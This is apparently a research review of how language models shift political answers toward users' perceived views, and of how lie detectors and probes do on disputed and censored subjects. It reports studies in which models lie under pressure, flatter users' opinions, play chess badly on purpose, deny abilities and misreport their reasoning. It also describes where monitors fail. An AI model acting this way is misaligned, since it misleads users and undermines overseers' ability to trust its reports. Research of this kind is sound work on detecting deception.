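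Fu and colleagues measured the gap between each model's responses to right-wing and left-wing cues. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 for identity cues but −5.2 for opinion cues, meaning it moved against the user's stated opinions. A sycophancy test based only on stated opinions would therefore have made it look independent. Llama 3.3 70B had a smaller gap for identity (4.6) than for opinion (10.3). Across the 13 models, the identity and opinion rankings had a correlation of −0.76.

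When the prompt included both the user's identity and their opinion, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the shifts from each cue alone. When the two conflicted, responses sometimes shifted toward the user's identity rather than their stated opinion. For example, when a user from a group labelled "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's commentary moved 6.9 points to the right of its baseline.

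Some of the movement may be ordinary tailoring, because the prompt told the model that it was providing an analysis for a user with the given background. The scores are also imprecise. In a check of 100 replies with both cues, the judges' ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.63. This imprecision alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as those between Kimi and Llama, but the exact order of the 13 models is uncertain.

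### Whether political tests measure the model or its guess about the asker

Even a question with no information about the user may not give a neutral baseline. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three sets of political questions that researchers often use to measure bias. All six leaned left on all three sets. On 500 of the survey questions that most divide Americans, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time.

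When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share of the models' answers that were closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%. A matching introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%. By the study's main measure, which compares the models' answers with survey responses, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

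Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume a left-leaning asker by default. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the asker identified as progressive and 19% when the asker identified as conservative.

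Other results in the same study weaken this explanation. If the models leaned left mainly to match the views of an imagined academic, introducing the asker as some other ordinary person should change their answers. Törnberg and Schimmel tried a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American" on 30 questions. The largest shift to the right was 0.035 on their scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The small effect of the progressive introduction could also mean that the models' positions were already left-leaning and had less room to move further left. And a model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican.

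The study is convincing evidence that a model's political answers depend heavily on who seems to be asking, but weaker evidence that the usual left lean is itself sycophancy. It also complicates Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that liberal claims scored high on probes without a persona, since those scores may depend on the user the model assumes as well as on the assistant role it plays.

### Users who argue instead of asking

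In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) included a neutral user as well as one who supported a claim and one who opposed it. Another language model played all three users in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, on 38 topics such as abortion, the death penalty and free will. The researchers counted a model as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent.

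When users asked for the model's opinion, the median sycophancy rate across 13 assistants was 50%. When users argued their side without asking for an opinion, it rose to 79%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 34% to 95%, and some models even made concessions on vaccines and evolution. But Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 8% in both settings, and Kimi K2 became slightly less sycophantic when users argued.

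The higher rate in debates may partly reflect how the judge, also a language model, interpreted concessions. A model that tells a user "that is a strong argument" may not have changed its position. Changing position in response to a good argument isn't necessarily sycophancy. On vaccines, researchers can check whether the model moved towards or away from the evidence, but they have no such check for the death penalty.

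### What a monitor for opinion sycophancy would need

A monitor here is a probe that reads a model's activations during use and flags replies that merely follow the user. Its training labels would have to be based on the model's baseline stance, which Baez and colleagues' data don't include. Researchers could measure that stance by asking the model about each claim in several wordings and posing as several neutral users, since no single prompt is certain to be neutral.

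They would also need to test both sides of each claim. The table shows invented figures for how often a model supports the claim "The death penalty is justified" with each kind of user.

| Neutral user | User who supports it | User who opposes it | Replies to label as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | none |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | agreement with supporters |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | much of the agreement with both |

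In the second row, researchers without a baseline would see the model agree with both users and might flag both replies as sycophantic. The baseline shows that the model opposes the death penalty anyway, so only its agreement with supporters is sycophantic. In the third row, the model often gives the user's answer even when nobody has stated a view, so researchers can estimate how much agreement the user's view caused but can't be sure whether it caused any single reply.

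Researchers could separate sycophancy from persuasion by presenting the same argument with and without the user's support. If a model changes its answer just as much when the argument comes from a newspaper, the argument probably explains the change. Wang and colleagues found that models answering exam questions followed an opinion more often when it began with "I believe" than with "They believe", so who holds an opinion can matter even when its content stays the same.

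The monitor would need opinion examples in its training data, because the factual probe's AUROC of 0.61 on opinions in Llama is too low to be useful. Adding them need not make the monitor worse on facts, since the probe trained on both kinds scored 0.92 on each. The examples should also cover different kinds of pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a user's stated answer to a factual question affected Llama 3.1 8B through one set of attention heads, while "Are you sure?" worked through another. A monitor trained only on stated opinions might therefore fail to detect when a model changes its answer because the user repeatedly expresses doubt. It might also miss the reaction to identity that Fu and colleagues found in Kimi.

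Finally, researchers would have to test the monitor on topics absent from its training data, because results on the training data can be misleading. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that would predict, before a model replied, whether it was about to drop a correct answer. The AUROC reached 0.81 in a small Qwen model and 0.71 in a small Llama model on the data used to find the direction, but at best 0.58 and 0.55 on new questions. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had objected, so it could find a strong signal when one existed. Baez and colleagues' probes performed much better on examples held back from training, but they read activations after the model had written its reply, when the text often already showed that the model had given in.

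## Whether lie detectors work on politically and morally disputed subjects

A model that adopts a user's opinion about the death penalty isn't lying if it had no opinion of its own. A lie is an assertion the speaker does not believe, made so that someone else will believe it. This definition doesn't require the assertion to be false, so a model could lie about abortion even if moral questions have no correct answers. But to test a lie detector, researchers need answers they already know are lies, so they have to establish what the model believes.

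### How the MASK benchmark identifies lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns the definition into a test with 1,500 scenarios. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement that the truth would undermine.

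Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the proposition three times under an ordinary assistant prompt. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model then works out which position each answer takes, if any. Let S be the model's position under pressure, B its consistent position under neutral questioning and T the correct answer. Then

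the model lies if S ≠ B

the model's belief is inaccurate if B ≠ T.

If the model's neutral answers conflict or show no knowledge, it counts as having "no belief" on that proposition, so its answer under pressure is not counted as a lie. If it avoids taking a position under pressure, its answer counts as evasive rather than as a lie.

Ten well-known models of the time lied in 27% to 63% of the scenarios. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87 with training computation) but were less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

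The test for lying does not use the correct answer, so researchers could in principle run it on a claim like "The death penalty is justified". But Ren and colleagues left out subjective and widely debated questions so that every lie would concern a verifiable fact.

### When a value claim can be a lie

The test applies to a value claim only if the model has a stable stance that it can misrepresent. The table applies the MASK benchmark's rules to invented answers about whether the death penalty is justified.

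| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "No" every time | "Yes" | a lie, unless the prompt changed the model's stance |
| "No" every time | Describes both sides | evasion |
| "No" in some wordings, "yes" in others | "Yes" | no belief to contradict |
| Declines to take a side every time | "Yes" | no belief to contradict |
| "No" every time | "I have no view on this" | a false report about its own stance |

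The cases in the middle rows may be common. Rewording alone disqualified more than half of Carro and colleagues' subjective questions, even though the prompt told the models to take a side. Without that instruction, chat models often decline to take one, which leaves no B to compare with S.

Suppose a model has no view on the death penalty but tells a voter that it is just. Ren and colleagues would not count this as a lie, because the model does not believe the opposite of what it said. Someone worried about political persuasion might still want to detect such statements, but a detector trained to recognise conflicts between belief and statement would have no conflict to find.

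Pressure can also change a model's stance instead of making the model hide it. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim new evidence, because a model might reasonably update its belief. Such changes are harder to avoid with values. A prompt about a murder victim's family contains no new evidence on the death penalty, but it could change a sincere person's answer. A researcher could ask the neutral question again after the pressured answer, with the family's story still in the conversation. If the model now answers "yes" to the neutral question too, a change of stance is more likely than a lie, although the model may just be staying consistent with its previous answer.

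Personas raise a similar difficulty, since a truth probe's output for a disputed claim can depend on the persona the model adopts. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this by measuring lies against the default assistant's answers. By that standard, a model told to be a "staunch conspiracy theorist" lies when it writes that the government filmed the Moon landing in Hollywood. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, covering 15 such personas and the default assistant. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both followed the same persona prompt.

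Their definition makes sense for facts, because a false claim about the Moon landing misleads readers whatever role the model is playing. It works less well for a speech against abortion that a user requested. If the default assistant takes no side, there is no position for the speech to contradict, and if the assistant does take a side, the user still knows that the speech is advocacy.

### Censored subjects in Chinese models

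Most of the lies in these datasets come from prompts that researchers wrote to elicit them, but censorship is a more natural source. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have knowledge they were trained to suppress.

To test lie detectors on these answers, researchers generated questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They used 10 for development and 90 for testing. To produce the reference facts, GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 20 times, GPT-5.2 extracted the factual claims from its answers, and Gemini 3 Flash checked them.

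An answer counted as truthful if it included more than half of the reference facts, contradicted none of them and scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty. It counted as untruthful if it included at most half and scored 50 or less. "Untruthful" therefore covers some answers that merely evade the question, which would not count as lies under the MASK benchmark. The researchers left out answers that met neither definition.

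The researchers trained a logistic probe on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to China. In each pair, the assistant made the same statement, but the user had asked for accurate information in one case and inaccurate information in the other. They compared the probe with two ways of asking the model about its answer. In one, the model judged the answer as if another model had written it. In the other, they asked the model in a follow-up question whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of untruthful answers that a method flags and the share of truthful answers that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%.

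| Model | Method | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Judges the answer as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Follow-up question | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Judges the answer as another model's | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Follow-up question | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
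| Qwen3-VL-8B | Probe | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship, reached 91.8% and 96.3% as a judge, though it had also supplied the reference facts. The larger censored Qwen model came fairly close to this when it judged its own answers as if they were someone else's. The probe did clearly worse than this self-judging in the larger model and about as well in the smaller one.

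The probe's false alarms in Qwen3-32B are a reason for caution about using it on political subjects. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, but it flagged 43% of truthful answers on censored subjects. It may have been responding partly to the subject, or to the model's guarded way of writing about it. The probes were also unreliable on other data. Their AUROCs were only 0.61 and 0.53 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and both were about 0.55 on answers to the 10 development questions, even though the researchers had used these data to help choose the layer and the wording of the instructions.

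These subjects are politically sensitive, but the claims are mostly factual. It is a matter of record that the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 for helping to draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. Whether they were right to detain him is a value question, and the study has no labels for such questions. A few reference facts include some judgement, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a clash at a Hong Kong metro station "further entrenched public suspicion". Agreement among American models is weaker evidence for such claims than for the date of an arrest.

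The method that worked best also has no obvious equivalent for values. The researchers asked the model whether an answer was factually accurate, unbiased and not evasive. If they asked whether "The government was right to detain Liu Xiaobo" was accurate, its answer could only indicate agreement or disagreement.

### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

A detector trained on many kinds of lie might learn what they have in common and then recognise lies about values too. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors learn what lies have in common. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, some of them drawn from the MASK benchmark. In one, the model represents a family with a public image to protect, and a local man asks whether one of the sons went to prison. In other settings, models played chess badly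 on purpose, denied an ability they had, or gave a false account of their reasoning.

These detectors were fine-tuned Gemma 3 models rather than probes. They read a conversation and answered a question such as "Did you lie?" with one letter. Training on half of the kinds of lie raised the AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. More varied training data didn't close the gap.

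The detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. Training on examples in which a model falsely denied being able to read ASCII art helped detect deliberately bad chess, since both involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. On this evidence, a detector trained on factual lies would be unlikely to work on insincere moral statements, which look quite different from most of the training examples.

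One of three possible explanations Hopkins and colleagues offer is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, earlier examples had taught the model that a star marks the correct option. It then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it from the content of the question, without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, the model is inventing a plausible reason, not hiding the real one. Training on "Did you lie?" would then not supply the missing information. Hopkins and colleagues did not examine activations to test this, but models detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves, which is consistent with the explanation.

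They also suggest that some answers labelled as lies may not be lies, because a model with little confidence in its answer may switch in response to a user's phrasing without representing the new answer as false. This concern affects their own labels, since they originally counted a change of answer after a hint as sycophancy, although answers also vary at random. When GPT-5 checked the labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed overall. For self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a text differently because the prompt presents it as the model's own, 46% were unstable.

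Finally, the context may change what the model believes. If a model playing a company's publicist believes, while in the role, that there is no safety problem, then its denial of one is not a lie. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise a change of context rather than lying.

All three explanations probably apply more strongly to disputed values than to facts. A model is more likely to have a weak or context-dependent stance on whether zoos are ethical than on whether a named person went to prison. Researchers also have no correct answer to check the labels against when the subject is a disputed value. If 46% of the labels in such a category are unstable, a detector could score well by learning what the labellers mistook for lying.

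Hopkins and colleagues used one fine-tuning method, so their result doesn't show that every general detector must fail. They note that methods based on internal representations might do better, although these methods have their own problems with transfer.

### False alarms when a model says it has no opinion

An early test on Mistral 7B used a linear lie detector trained on facts and matching lies. The test included requests for opinions, such as the model's favourite colour. The detector mostly did not flag these opinions as dishonest, though the researcher had expected it to because the model would have to make them up. It did quite consistently flag responses in which the model said that it had no personal preferences, or equivocated about whether saving money was better than spending it.

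The detector may have given these alarms because it responded to negation, which is a simpler explanation than that the model has preferences and was hiding them. When the researcher supplied the reply to "Do you like dogs?", the detector gave an alarm for "No" but not for "Yes". It also gave alarms for fiction and for correct code. Adding fiction to the training data as honest text fixed the problem with fiction, but not the problem with reasoning questions.

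The same weakness appears in much more recent work on larger models. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. An honest denial and a lie can have identical wording. In their data for Llama 3.3 70B, the reply "I do not know the answer." occurred 78 times as a lie and 112 times as an honest statement.

Several directions were built by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between their average activations. A direction based on characters who deny what they know flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether or not the reply was true. On the identically worded replies, all of these directions scored within the range of random directions at Llama's middle layer.

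Disputed subjects create the same problem, because "I don't take sides on abortion" can be honest from a model without a stance or false from a model that has one. A detector that responds to the wording would treat both alike. Since models often give such replies, the detector could produce many false alarms on the subjects where people most want to know whether a model is being candid.

Al Zami and colleagues had some success with a direction that keeps the wording constant. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places. They wrote the same denials after every question and computed

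knowledge direction = mean activation after answerable questions − mean activation after unanswerable questions.

The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. Because the wording was the same, it cannot explain the separation.

Researchers could build a similar direction for stances. They would collect one set of questions on which a model's position stays the same across wordings and neutral askers, and another on which it changes, then write "I have no opinion on this" after every question. The main risk is that the two sets would differ in subject. A text classifier could tell Al Zami and colleagues' answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Questions on which models have firm views, such as whether a judge should take bribes, may be just as easy to tell apart from open controversies.

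### Whether a probe adds anything to asking

Asking the larger censored model directly worked better than using the probe. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the question. The highest scores may be somewhat inflated, because another language model labelled the conversations and both models may have relied on the same clues in the text.

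On plain factual questions, the evidence is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues compared a correctness direction with the probabilities that models gave to each possible answer, which is not quite the same as asking the models. On TruthfulQA, a direction learned from 50 of the benchmark's own questions was 38 to 52 percentage points more accurate than the probabilities. In the three smallest models, a direction learned from science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA. When a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, using the science direction to choose among five answers gave 35.3% accuracy, against 36.0% without it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with simple features of the question, such as its subject and difficulty. Hidden states improved predictions of an answer's correctness by about 3 percentage points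 or less.

A probe should be most useful when a model is hiding something, because questioning the model works only if it cooperates. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that reading concealed knowledge from a model's internals adds information beyond behavioural cues, most of all when the model conceals confidently.

For disputed values, a probe should be compared with asking the model for its stance under several neutral conditions, as the MASK benchmark does for facts. If that stance differs from what the model tells a particular user, researchers can see the inconsistency without a probe. A probe would add something only if the model also misreported its stance under neutral questioning, but then researchers would have no record of the real stance to check the probe against. They could get one by training a model to hide a known moral stance, as long as the training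 didn't change the stance.

### What an alarm would justify

How seriously to take an alarm depends on how often the model lies as well as on the detector. If a share *r* of answers are lies, and the detector flags a share *d* of the lies and a share *f* of the honest answers, then the share of alarms that are correct is

d × r / [d × r + f × (1 − r)].

Al Zami and colleagues set cutoffs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. At these cutoffs, the best of six detectors caught 47% of the lies. The table compares this result with that of the probe for Qwen3-32B, treating the probe's untruthful answers as lies.

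| Detector | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Correct alarms if 1% of answers are lies | Correct alarms if 10% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result in Al Zami and colleagues | 47% | 1% | 32% | 84% |
| Probe on censored subjects | 86% | 43% | 2% | 18% |

When lies are rare, even the better detector would usually be wrong when it flags an answer as a lie. It also needs a set of answers on the same subject that are known to be honest in order to set its cutoff. For abortion, researchers could get such a set only by first measuring the model's stance. A cutoff taken from ordinary conversations could fail as badly as it did on the censored subjects.

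Suppose a lie detector flags a model's statement to a user that abortion is morally wrong. The flag would be a reason to ask the model the same question in other wordings and on behalf of users with different politics. It would not show that abortion is permissible, because an insincere statement can still be true. It also would not show that the model believes abortion is permissible, because the model may have no stable view.

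A researcher should also score other replies to the same question, including "Abortion is not morally wrong" and "I have no opinion". If the detector flags all three, it is probably responding to the subject. If it flags only the statement that contradicts a stance the model has expressed consistently elsewhere, that is reasonable evidence that the model was insincere, as long as nobody had asked it to argue that side. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag a model that sincerely endorsed something cruel, so an unflagged answer is not necessarily acceptable.
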